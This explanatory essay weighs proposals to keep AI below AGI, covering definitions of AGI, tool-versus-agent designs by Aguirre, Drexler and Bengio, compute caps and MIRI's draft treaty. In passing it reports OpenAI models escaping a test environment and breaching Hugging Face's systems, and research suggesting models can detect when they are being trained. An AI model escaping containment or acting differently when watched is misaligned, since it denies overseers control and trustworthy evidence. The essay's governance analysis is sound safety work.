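# Limiting the power of AI short of AGI, and whether AI progress can help do it

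## What would it mean to stop AI short of general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies are trying to build it, or something close to it. Many researchers, public figures and employees of those companies want to limit how powerful AI becomes, at least until people understand it better. Their proposals range from building narrower products to capping the computing power that goes into a model.

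People often conflate two questions about stopping short of AGI. The first is whether companies and governments can hold AI's power below that level at all. The second is whether AI below that level could help them do it, for example by checking that the parties to an agreement comply. The answer to one can be yes while the answer to the other is no. Inspectors and export licences might be enough to enforce a cap on computing power without help from AI. AI might also turn out to be very good at inspecting data centres while no government is willing to order an inspection. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), one of the fullest cases for stopping short of AGI, Anthony Aguirre claims that AI tools can help people govern powerful AI. That claim needs its own evidence, separate from the case for a limit.

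### How developers make and run a frontier model

A frontier model is among the most generally capable models at a given date. Today's frontier models are neural networks, very large sets of numbers (called weights or parameters) that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers set these numbers by training the network rather than writing them by hand. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a computer feeds the network passages from an enormous body of text, compares its prediction of the next piece with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly each time to shrink the error. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that predicting the next word well requires considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar, as Musser (2026) reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

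In a later stage called reinforcement learning, the network attempts tasks, and the developer's software strengthens whatever led to success, such as a correct proof or a program that runs. Developers also train the model to behave as they want, which they call alignment. OpenAI credits all of these stages for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it launched on 3 September 2026. OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics processors at a site in Texas for its largest training run so far, and gave other AI models a significant role in supervising the training, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The trained model is still a mass of numbers that nobody can read like ordinary code, so developers have to test it to find out what it can do.

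Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. A common rule of thumb for language models is six FLOP per parameter for each piece of training text, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion pieces of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This total, called training compute, only loosely measures the model's skill, since better methods can produce the same ability with fewer operations (algorithmic progress).

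Running the finished model is called inference. By the same kind of estimate, it takes about two FLOP per parameter for each piece of text, so one answer takes very little computation compared with the training run, though the total over millions of users is not small. A frontier training run needs a huge cluster of chips for a long time, while inference can happen almost anywhere with suitable hardware, which is one reason so many proposals for limits focus on training.

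A model on its own only produces output. To make it act, developers wrap it in ordinary software called a harness, and the two together form an agent. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) compares the model to an expert locked in a room who can only pass notes under the door. The harness is the program outside that reads each note, runs the errand and decides what information goes back in. Anthropic accidentally exposed a harness in March 2026, when it published the code of its programming assistant, Claude Code. The code ran to more than 500,000 lines and included none of the model. Researchers at two universities estimated that 98.4% of it was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model requests an action, the program carries it out, and the cycle repeats. A company can therefore make its product considerably more powerful by improving the harness, without training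 anything new, and a limit that applies only to training will not cover those improvements.

### Where the definitions put the line

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in 1997 in an article on automated arms production, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently a few years afterwards as a book title, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reports that Gubrud meant machines usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. The definition is still unsettled, and Kahn (2026) writes in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI’* that everyone in the industry uses the term but no two groups use it the same way.

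Some definitions of AGI concern what a system can do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and adapts tests that psychologists give to people. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing, November 2026), Wharton professor Ethan Mollick limits his working definition, meant for judging new models, to computer work. By contrast, the forecasting site Metaculus includes a robot in its definition, as *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) describes. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, puts learning ahead of performance in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

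| Definition | What a system must do | Where that leaves existing systems |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas, in Musser | Handle an open-ended range of tasks, including ones without direct training | The chatbots of 2023 already qualified |
| Mollick, in One Useful Thing | Equal most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer | Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) is "almost" there |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | GPT-5 (2025) scored roughly 57%, according to Kahn |
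| ARC Prize | Acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can | No claim that GPT-6 Astra qualifies |
| Metaculus, in *How Far Are We From AGI* | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and hard cognitive tests, and assemble a model car | Software alone cannot qualify |

A law that simply banned AGI would have come three years too late under the first of these definitions, and under the last it would allow any system without a body, however intelligent. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects more fundamentally that human thinking is not really general, and that a definition based on performance has no natural measure, only a growing number of benchmarks. It proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks instead.

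At least one contract has depended on the definition of AGI. Kahn writes that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly defined it as a system capable of generating $100 billion in profits. The companies have since replaced the AGI trigger with a fixed term, according to Huxiu. If two companies preferred a fixed date to a definition of AGI, governments drafting a treaty will probably also want something easier to check, such as FLOP or a score on a named test.

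Superintelligence is a further threshold, at which AI is far more capable than the best humans, or than whole human organisations, at nearly all intellectual tasks. People use this term loosely too, and some now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. It helps to distinguish the breadth of a system's abilities from their level. A pocket calculator is superhuman and narrow, as Musser notes, while the first large language models were general and barely articulate. Aguirre adds autonomy as a third property and reserves AGI for systems that score high on all three.

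### How near the line is

The best-known recent dispute concerns GPT-6 Astra and a test called ARC-AGI-3. The test consists of small game-like environments with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. Humans can solve all the environments. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored 7.8%.

On launch day ARC Prize published two results for Astra, which differed because of the harness: 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. With the Standard harness, Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed. With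 the Provider Adapter harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting.

In July 2026, OpenAI had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that the official set-up understated GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize replied that a uniform set-up keeps comparisons fair, as The Decoder reported. Both points seem right, since the higher score is better evidence of what a customer can get out of Astra and the lower one is better for comparing models. Much of the press compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the two set-ups. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this to 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large jump in one generation.

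People disagree about whether this makes Astra AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". ARC Prize did not agree, even though Astra had used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels in the Provider Adapter harness. It pointed out that its environments are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike the real world. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of the industry, called the system impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but he expected plenty of trouble on open-ended tasks and said that nobody outside the company knew how robust its abilities were. He later told Huang that he had offered "no evidence and no definitions".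 Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* criticizes Marcus for helping to write a definition of AGI and then moving to a list of ten requirements, several of which look more like superintelligence.

The models of November 2026 sharpened the disagreement but did not settle it. Levent Alpoge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. The AI researcher Yann LeCun answered that AI still could not drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in about 20 hours of practice (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate*, 2026). Mollick calls the present state "jagged AGI", expert in many areas and well behind people in others. GPT-6.2 Astra fits that description. In *Astra 6.2’s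 Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz found that it could solve extremely hard problems but was bad at working out what the user had asked for.

AGI is very close, and may already exist, under definitions that count only intellectual work at a computer. It is further off under definitions that require human-like learning or physical skill. Anyone who wants to stop before AGI has to say which definition they mean, because under the looser ones the practical question is already how much further to go.

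### What makes a system dangerously powerful

Misuse and loss of control are two dangers that recur in the arguments for a limit. Misuse is the more familiar of the two, and includes people using AI to attack computer networks or to design weapons that they could not have designed alone. Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot stop or correct them. Aguirre thinks this is unavoidable with superhuman autonomous systems. Nobody has built such systems yet, but milder cases of loss of control exist. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

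Concentration of power would remain a danger even if every AI system obeyed perfectly. A few companies or governments could take over so much economic and political activity that everyone else loses any say. Measures that reduce one danger can also increase another. For example, restricting a strong model to a few approved users makes misuse less likely but gives those users an advantage over everyone else.

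AI can pose a serious cybersecurity danger without general intelligence, so a limit set at AGI would be too high to prevent it. OpenAI has classed Astra as "critical" for cybersecurity, its first model at that level, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in November the company limited another model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved security customers after the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. Astra is a broad system that is dangerous in one field, so it is weak evidence about narrow tools built for a single purpose.

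### Stopping for good, stopping until, and slowing down

A permanent stop would rule out AI beyond some level forever. Almost no prominent proposal goes that far, and even Aguirre allows that humanity may one day choose to build more powerful systems. A conditional stop lasts until a stated condition is met, such as proof that a system is controllable. Under a slowdown, development continues at a lower speed. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, gives the example of a cap on training compute that rises only gradually. She also points out that if developers stopped building stronger models tomorrow, everyone could keep using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they do today.

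Each kind of stop can fail for a different reason. A permanent stop must be enforced indefinitely, even as governments change and computing gets cheaper. A slowdown requires outsiders to be able to measure the speed of AI development. A conditional stop requires agreement on what would count as proof of safety. Without that agreement, it either becomes permanent by default or ends when someone loses patience.

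The best-known public appeals have moved between these positions. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (2023), a nonprofit, asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the pause, but Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company to do so, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety*. On 22 October 2025 the same institute released a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus that developers will build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, called this a global ban, in contrast to the temporary pause of 2023. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026)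 quotes Russell, who also signed, as saying it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The text supports either reading, since it doesn't specify who would judge whether the conditions are met. The third appeal, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026. Willison counted 1,324 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, who has since argued for pacing in his own essays. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but complained that there is no means of slowing all frontier companies together. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed one candidate for such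 a tool, a measure of how well its models predict text, which Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #196*.

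## Could narrower tools deliver what people want from AGI?

People who call for a pause or a slowdown are asking others to give something up. Some researchers think most of that sacrifice is unnecessary, because systems deliberately made narrower or less independent than AGI could provide most of what people want from it. If they are right, a limit on AI would be much easier to accept. Aguirre, a physics professor, makes this case at length.

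### Three properties, and which systems have them

Aguirre describes AI systems by their autonomy (how far they act without a person), their generality (how wide a range of tasks they can handle) and their intelligence (how well they do those tasks). He thinks a system becomes dangerous when it is high in all three, a combination that only humans had when he wrote in March 2025. The reasoning is that a narrow system has few ways around the people who control it, however good it is in its own domain. A passive system depends on somebody to carry out its suggestions, and people can catch and correct a system that does its tasks poorly. A system that is high in all three can replace people entirely, leaving them no obvious way to stay in charge.

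He calls AI outside this overlap Tool AI if people can control it. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, he warns that systems with two of the three properties still carry higher risks and need a lot of management. The first three rows below are his examples. The others apply his scheme to systems he discusses and to GPT-6 Astra.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence at its tasks |
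|---|---|---|---|
| Auction-bidding bot | High | Low | Low |
| Small language model | Low | High | Low |
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | Low | Low | Superhuman |
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | Superhuman |
| Driverless car | High | Low on paper | Roughly human |
| GPT-4 | Low | High | Roughly human |
| GPT-6 Astra in a harness | High at a computer | High | Expert in many fields |

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, is the easy case for narrower tools. It does one job very well and takes no actions. Aguirre estimates that training it took a hundred-thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4, which would be about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP based on his estimate for GPT-4.

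Driverless cars are harder to classify as narrow or general. Driving is nominally one narrow task, and relatively small AI systems can do it fairly reliably. But Aguirre accepts that a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to be as reliable as people demand on public roads. For example, it drives better if it can infer that a child may be chasing a ball that rolls into the street. Developers of a narrow product can therefore end up making it more general just to get it to work.

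GPT-4 was general and reasonably competent, but it mostly acted only when prompted. Aguirre thinks the models of that period were tool-like partly by design, but largely because they were too unreliable to be trusted with complex actions. A 20-step task needs about 97% reliability at each step to succeed half the time. A model that is passive because it is unreliable will stop being passive as it improves.

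Today's agents are in the overlap or very close to it. Inside a harness, GPT-6 Astra can carry out long sequences of actions in many different fields, and the OpenAI models that breached Hugging Face were highly autonomous. These systems still fall short of Aguirre's strict definition of full AGI, which requires the level of top human experts at essentially all cognitive tasks. He also concedes that pushing hard on one of the three properties tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models to be bad at planning, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. A policy of building only tools now means taking autonomy away from products that people already pay for, whereas when he wrote, it mostly meant leaving autonomy out of future products.

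Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little by staying with tools. He argues that nuclear physics already has physicists, and that better instruments would help them more than an artificial colleague would. He quotes a guess by Michael Webb, an economist who used to work at DeepMind, that models of GPT-4's size could power 20 or 30 years of economic growth if companies kept refining them and built nothing bigger. Aguirre admits that some cures would arrive later without AGI.

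He thinks control requires people to make the important decisions themselves. When a tool acts alone, he wants its developer to give a numerical probability of failure and justify it, as engineers do in other safety-critical fields. He expects that meeting this standard will require architectures quite different from today's. One option he likes is to combine many components, none of them close to AGI, into a larger system whose workings people can follow.

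### Many bounded services in place of one agent

Aguirre credits that idea partly to Eric Drexler. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that people picture advanced AI as a mind because they model it on human decision makers. He started instead from how engineers make AI. They choose a task, design and train a system, test it, release it, and use what they learn to improve the next version. Specialised AI systems can take over these steps one at a time. Once they have taken over most of them, the process as a whole can produce new AI services on request. Drexler calls this end point Comprehensive AI Services.

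Suppose a hospital wants to translate its discharge notes into a language that no existing product covers. Under Drexler's model, the hospital orders a translator from the development services rather than asking an all-purpose agent to learn the language. The services train and test the translator, while people set the objective and approve the result. The translator only translates and doesn't rewrite itself. Developers use the experience from every copy to produce a better version. The whole system can learn to do almost anything, though no single product in it can.

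Developers can limit the information and resources that each service receives. They can also have separate services check one another's work, and Drexler argues that collusion between them would be fragile and easy to disrupt. He also notes that a system that only gives advice could still manipulate the people who read it. If developers optimize a planning service for what its clients achieve, they favour plans that influence the clients' decisions. If they instead optimize it for the results each option would have if the client chose it, they remove the reason to steer anyone. The client then gets a list of options with projected costs and risks.

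None of this keeps AI below AGI by most definitions. Drexler expected the services together to reach a superintelligent level and to speed up AI research itself, so his proposal restricts the form AI takes but not its total power. He acknowledged that the services could empower bad actors and help somebody build the kind of agent he wanted to make unnecessary. The industry has also moved toward general models rather than separate narrow services. In a product like Claude Code, one general model does the planning, the programming and much of the checking.

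### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio proposes keeping an AI's generality but removing its goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the ability to act on the world. They give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be highly intelligent but has no affordances. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would be very intelligent but have no goals and almost no affordances. In Aguirre's terms, it could be high in generality and intelligence, and only its lack of autonomy would keep it out of the overlap of all three.

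Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the available data and weights each theory by its probability. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, theory) × P(theory | data)

Suppose one theory of a disease has a weight of 0.7 and implies a 90% chance that a certain drug works, while a second has a weight of 0.3 and implies a 20% chance. The system should report 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%. Each question has one correct probability given the data, so an ideal system could not choose an answer for its effect on the reader. A real system could only approximate this ideal.

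*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) turned this into a formal safety argument. The argument depends heavily on two features of the training, one of which is contextualization. This means relabelling the training text so that a claim X becomes "this person wrote X". Only statements such as measurements and proofs keep the plain factual form. The model then has to explain why the person wrote X, and one of the candidate explanations must be that X is true. Users can later ask about X itself. An ordinary language model, by contrast, learns what people tend to write, including when they are lying or protecting themselves.

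The other feature, consequence invariance, means that developers train on a fixed dataset and never reward or select a version of the model based on what its answers caused. They could not use reinforcement learning from user approval, for example, because it rewards answers for their effect on the user. The model can still predict the consequences of an action, including the consequences of publishing its own prediction.

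Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with about the same training error, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false reassurances, and that C is small because nothing in the training rewards them. The proof depends on both claims. C might not be small if a hidden goal formed inside the network for some reason other than reward, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully solved how to find out what a model has learned but doesn't show in its output.

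This is more a theory than a product. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but provide no finished algorithm. Their analysis also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of any agent that somebody builds on top of the predictor. Bengio is scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes building such agents as a direction of its current research.

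LawZero researchers have also experimented on existing language models. Their results support the motive for the design but do not test the design itself. They disturbed a model's internal activity during one sentence of a text, then asked the model which sentence it was. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers have used one of the types of disturbance they tested in training, so a model might be able to recognize when it is being trained. If it can, good behaviour in training is weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards.

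Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to help human scientists, to help people build superintelligence more safely, and to act as a guardrail that estimates the harm from another system's proposed actions and blocks the risky ones. Like Drexler, they propose a safer kind of powerful AI rather than a limit on AI's power.

### Why people turn tools into agents

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that anyone who has built a good tool has also built most of an agent, an objection that applies to all of these proposals. Branwen was answering Holden Karnofsky, who had used Google Maps as his model of a safe system. It calculates the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. Karnofsky's agent does the same calculation and then carries out the result, but carrying it out adds little difficulty.

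Branwen thinks competition will push users of narrower tools to automate the remaining human steps. If a human check takes a fraction h of a process's time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. A person who accounts for half the delay in high-frequency trading therefore limits the firm to twice its present speed, however good its software becomes. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, the humans used to add a lot by choosing among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games.

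Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses for itself which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run next can learn more from the same resources. Branwen adds that an agent can always refrain from acting, so it should never do worse than a tool, provided it has had enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Some current models don't seem to meet that condition. Zheng et al. (2026), in *NewtonBench*, had models search for scientific laws and found that access to a code interpreter could make the more capable ones worse at the task, because they settled too early on a mediocre answer.

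That exception is small, and Branwen has been right on the commercial question. AI companies sold chatbots first and then moved on to agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes this to demand from users. It adds that engineers can't keep a model docile just by wanting to, because training a model to be effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes another route from tool to agent. If someone asks a powerful planning tool how best to reach a goal, the best plan may well be to put the tool itself in charge.

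Drexler argues that people want services, and that bounded systems can deliver them. He sees little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to a machine, even where the work below that level is automatic. He also distinguishes taking part in a process from guiding and monitoring it, which people can do without slowing each step. This kind of oversight works well for AI research, where a person can review a week's results at once, but poorly for trading or air combat, where a check is worth little unless it comes before the action. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a post in which Drexler wrote that he never meant to dismiss worries about agents.

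Bengio and colleagues concede that people can turn their system, Scientist AI, into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal, doing it, reporting what happened and asking again. They would rely on guardrails, security and law to prevent this. In the 2026 version, separate code that people can inspect takes any actions, and the predictor serves as a check on it. If the predictor is honest, this should make for a safer agent, but a competitor could still sell a faster one without the check.

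Aguirre would regulate the choice instead of leaving it to the market. He would impose hard caps on computing power and strict liability for harm from systems that are high in all three properties. Developers of more limited systems would get a safe harbour from that liability. These rules are the most direct reply to Branwen, because they would make agents more expensive to sell. Regulators would still have to notice when somebody turned a tool into an agent, and that change may require only a new harness.

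### How well specialised systems keep up

A company that wanted to sell only bounded tools would probably still start from a general model, because a model trained only on medical papers, for example, would lack many of the skills that general pretraining provides. Drexler replies that a system can have broad knowledge and a narrow job. The translation systems of 2019, for instance, learned from open-ended text but only translated. Aguirre suggests spending half of a fixed compute budget on general pretraining and the rest on making the model superhuman in a narrow area. Both approaches could produce good tools, but the developer would also have a general model, and anyone who obtained it could train it for something else.

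How specialised systems compare with general ones depends on the field. In medicine, Google reported in July 2025 that MedGemma, a model with 27 billion parameters, scored 87.7% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of medical licensing exams. That was within three points of DeepSeek R1, a much larger general model, at about a tenth of the running cost. However, Google built MedGemma from one of its own general models, and exam scores are weak evidence of how well a model would do in treating patients.

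In mathematics, general systems have done better than specialised ones. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 points out of 42 and took up to three days on some problems. The following year, a general Gemini model scored 35 within the contest's time limit. The announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis also came from work with a general model.

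Neither narrow nor general AI had a long record in the laboratory sciences by the end of 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries as short, and mentions Google's AI Co-Scientist, which researchers validated in three areas of biomedicine. It also reports that most AI models for science come from universities and governments, while industry dominates general-purpose AI. Scientists therefore build many of their specialised tools outside the frontier companies, and a limit on the next general model would probably not affect most of that work. Open-ended research would lose more, because nobody can specify in advance what a narrow tool should do.

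## Could a limit on training compute hold?

Any rule against building the next general model needs a test that an inspector can apply, and generality is hard to test. Most proposals therefore limit training compute, which is a crude measure. Aguirre admits in *How to not build AGI*, another chapter of his essay, that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer to limit what a model can do, as would Anthropic's Dario Amodei. But Scher and colleagues point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Developers know roughly how much compute a run will take in advance, because they have to pay for the chips.

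Compute is also expensive and concentrated. Anyone can copy software for almost nothing and send it across a border, but the chips for a frontier training run are scarce and only a few companies can make them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Governments could realistically find the large clusters, but probably not every computer that can run a finished model, so a limit works best if it takes effect before anyone trains a dangerous model.

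As a formula, the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter for each piece of training text is

C = 6ND

where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of pieces of text, or tokens. About two of the six operations go into the model's prediction and about four into working out how to adjust the network. A model with 10¹¹ parameters and 2 × 10¹² training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

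For models that use only part of the network for each token, N counts only the parameters in use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3 × 10²⁴ that Scher and colleagues cite. An inspector can do this calculation before a run starts, then check it against the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran.

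### Where the lines fall

The European Union's AI Act already sets a threshold for training compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It may still train and sell the model, and it can argue that the presumption is wrong in its case.

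Aguirre would also start at 10²⁵ FLOP, with a reporting requirement, but he adds a ban at 10²⁷. He counts all the compute behind a model's output and separately caps a system's speed at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. That is roughly the combined speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which many proposals use as a yardstick.

| Line | Training compute (FLOP) | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, monitoring | 10²² | The developer needs inspectors' approval |
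| Scher and colleagues, further training of existing models | 10²³ | Ban |
| Scher and colleagues, new models | 10²⁴ | Ban |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties |
| Aguirre, reporting | 10²⁵ | The developer reports its compute to a regulator |
| Aguirre, cap | 10²⁷ | Ban |

The two bans on new models differ by a factor of a thousand because they have different purposes. Aguirre wants his cap to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He doubts that a compute limit would stop disruptive AGI unless it were quite low, and relies on liability and licensing to do that. When he proposed his cap in 2025, it was higher than the compute used in any training run. Scher and colleagues want to halt development before AI can automate AI research, so they set their limit slightly below the compute used to train the leading models of August 2025. The lower limit is the relevant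 one for anyone who wants to stop short of AGI. The model in the worked example would exceed it by 20%.

### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley whose leaders wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In November 2025 they published a draft treaty with a commentary on each article. The treaty would ban developing superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell how close a given model is to that point, so its practical rules cover compute, chips and research.

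Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Further training of existing models would have a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP, because developers had already made between 50 and 100 models above the main threshold by mid-2025. Many of these are open-weight, so governments can't stop people from running them, but Scher and colleagues think governments could stop large modifications.

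A developer who wanted to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need permission. It would have to provide its code, its data and an estimate of the compute, and inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing at the site. The run could use only techniques on an approved list. An international technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it showed worrying abilities. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval. The technical body could also exempt activities such as safety testing, medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the ban's threshold.

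People could go on using existing AI. Governments would have 120 days to find and start monitoring every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so breaking the ban with an unmonitored cluster would be slow.

The restrictions on research would cover better methods of training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many sites, and improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. Officials would sort this work into controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, and prohibited research, which member states could not fund, host, teach or publish. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal. Each country would have an agency to explain the rules to researchers and punish violations.

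Any country could join, but the United States and China would be in charge. They would be the initial members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Countries outside the agreement would find it very hard to buy AI chips, which would give them a reason to join. Scher and colleagues want nearly universal membership because they expect partial pauses to fail quickly. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

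Members could request inspections of suspected sites. After the council approved a request, the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. People who reported violations would get legal protection, and asylum if they needed it. Punishment would start with measures such as sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage an AI project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its data centre by force. The other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. Countries outside the agreement could be targets too. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

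These provisions are weakest against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Inspections need the council's consensus, so as long as those two are its only members, either can block an inspection of its own sites. Each would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies to monitor the other, and the draft tries to help them by giving both governments everything the technical body learns. It is also hard to see who could make either country surrender its data centres if it left the agreement.

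The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving alignment problems and broadly agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. They think this could take decades, and concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet. Their plan therefore includes a gradual route that begins with declarations and exchanges of information between the United States and China.

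### How quickly better methods would erode a cap

A cap that lasts for decades has to survive decades of algorithmic progress. Suppose a developer wants to match a model that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training runs of 2025, while staying within 10²⁴. Its methods have to become 500 times as efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, the developer has to wait

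t = ln 500 / ln r

years. The answer depends enormously on r. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed for pretraining fell by about 3× a year between 2012 and 2023. Other estimates are similar: *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three between roughly 3× and 4×, including a guess by Amodei. According to MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), however, the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025 improved by something like 16× to 60× a year. At the low end, Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts the rate at about 1.6× when the data and the size of the model stay fixed.

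| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Basis | Years to a 500-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Gundlach | 13.2 |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues | 5.7 |
| 6× | Intermediate value, for illustration | 3.5 |
| 16× | MIRI Technical Governance Team, lower figure | 2.2 |
| 60× | MIRI Technical Governance Team, upper figure | 1.5 |

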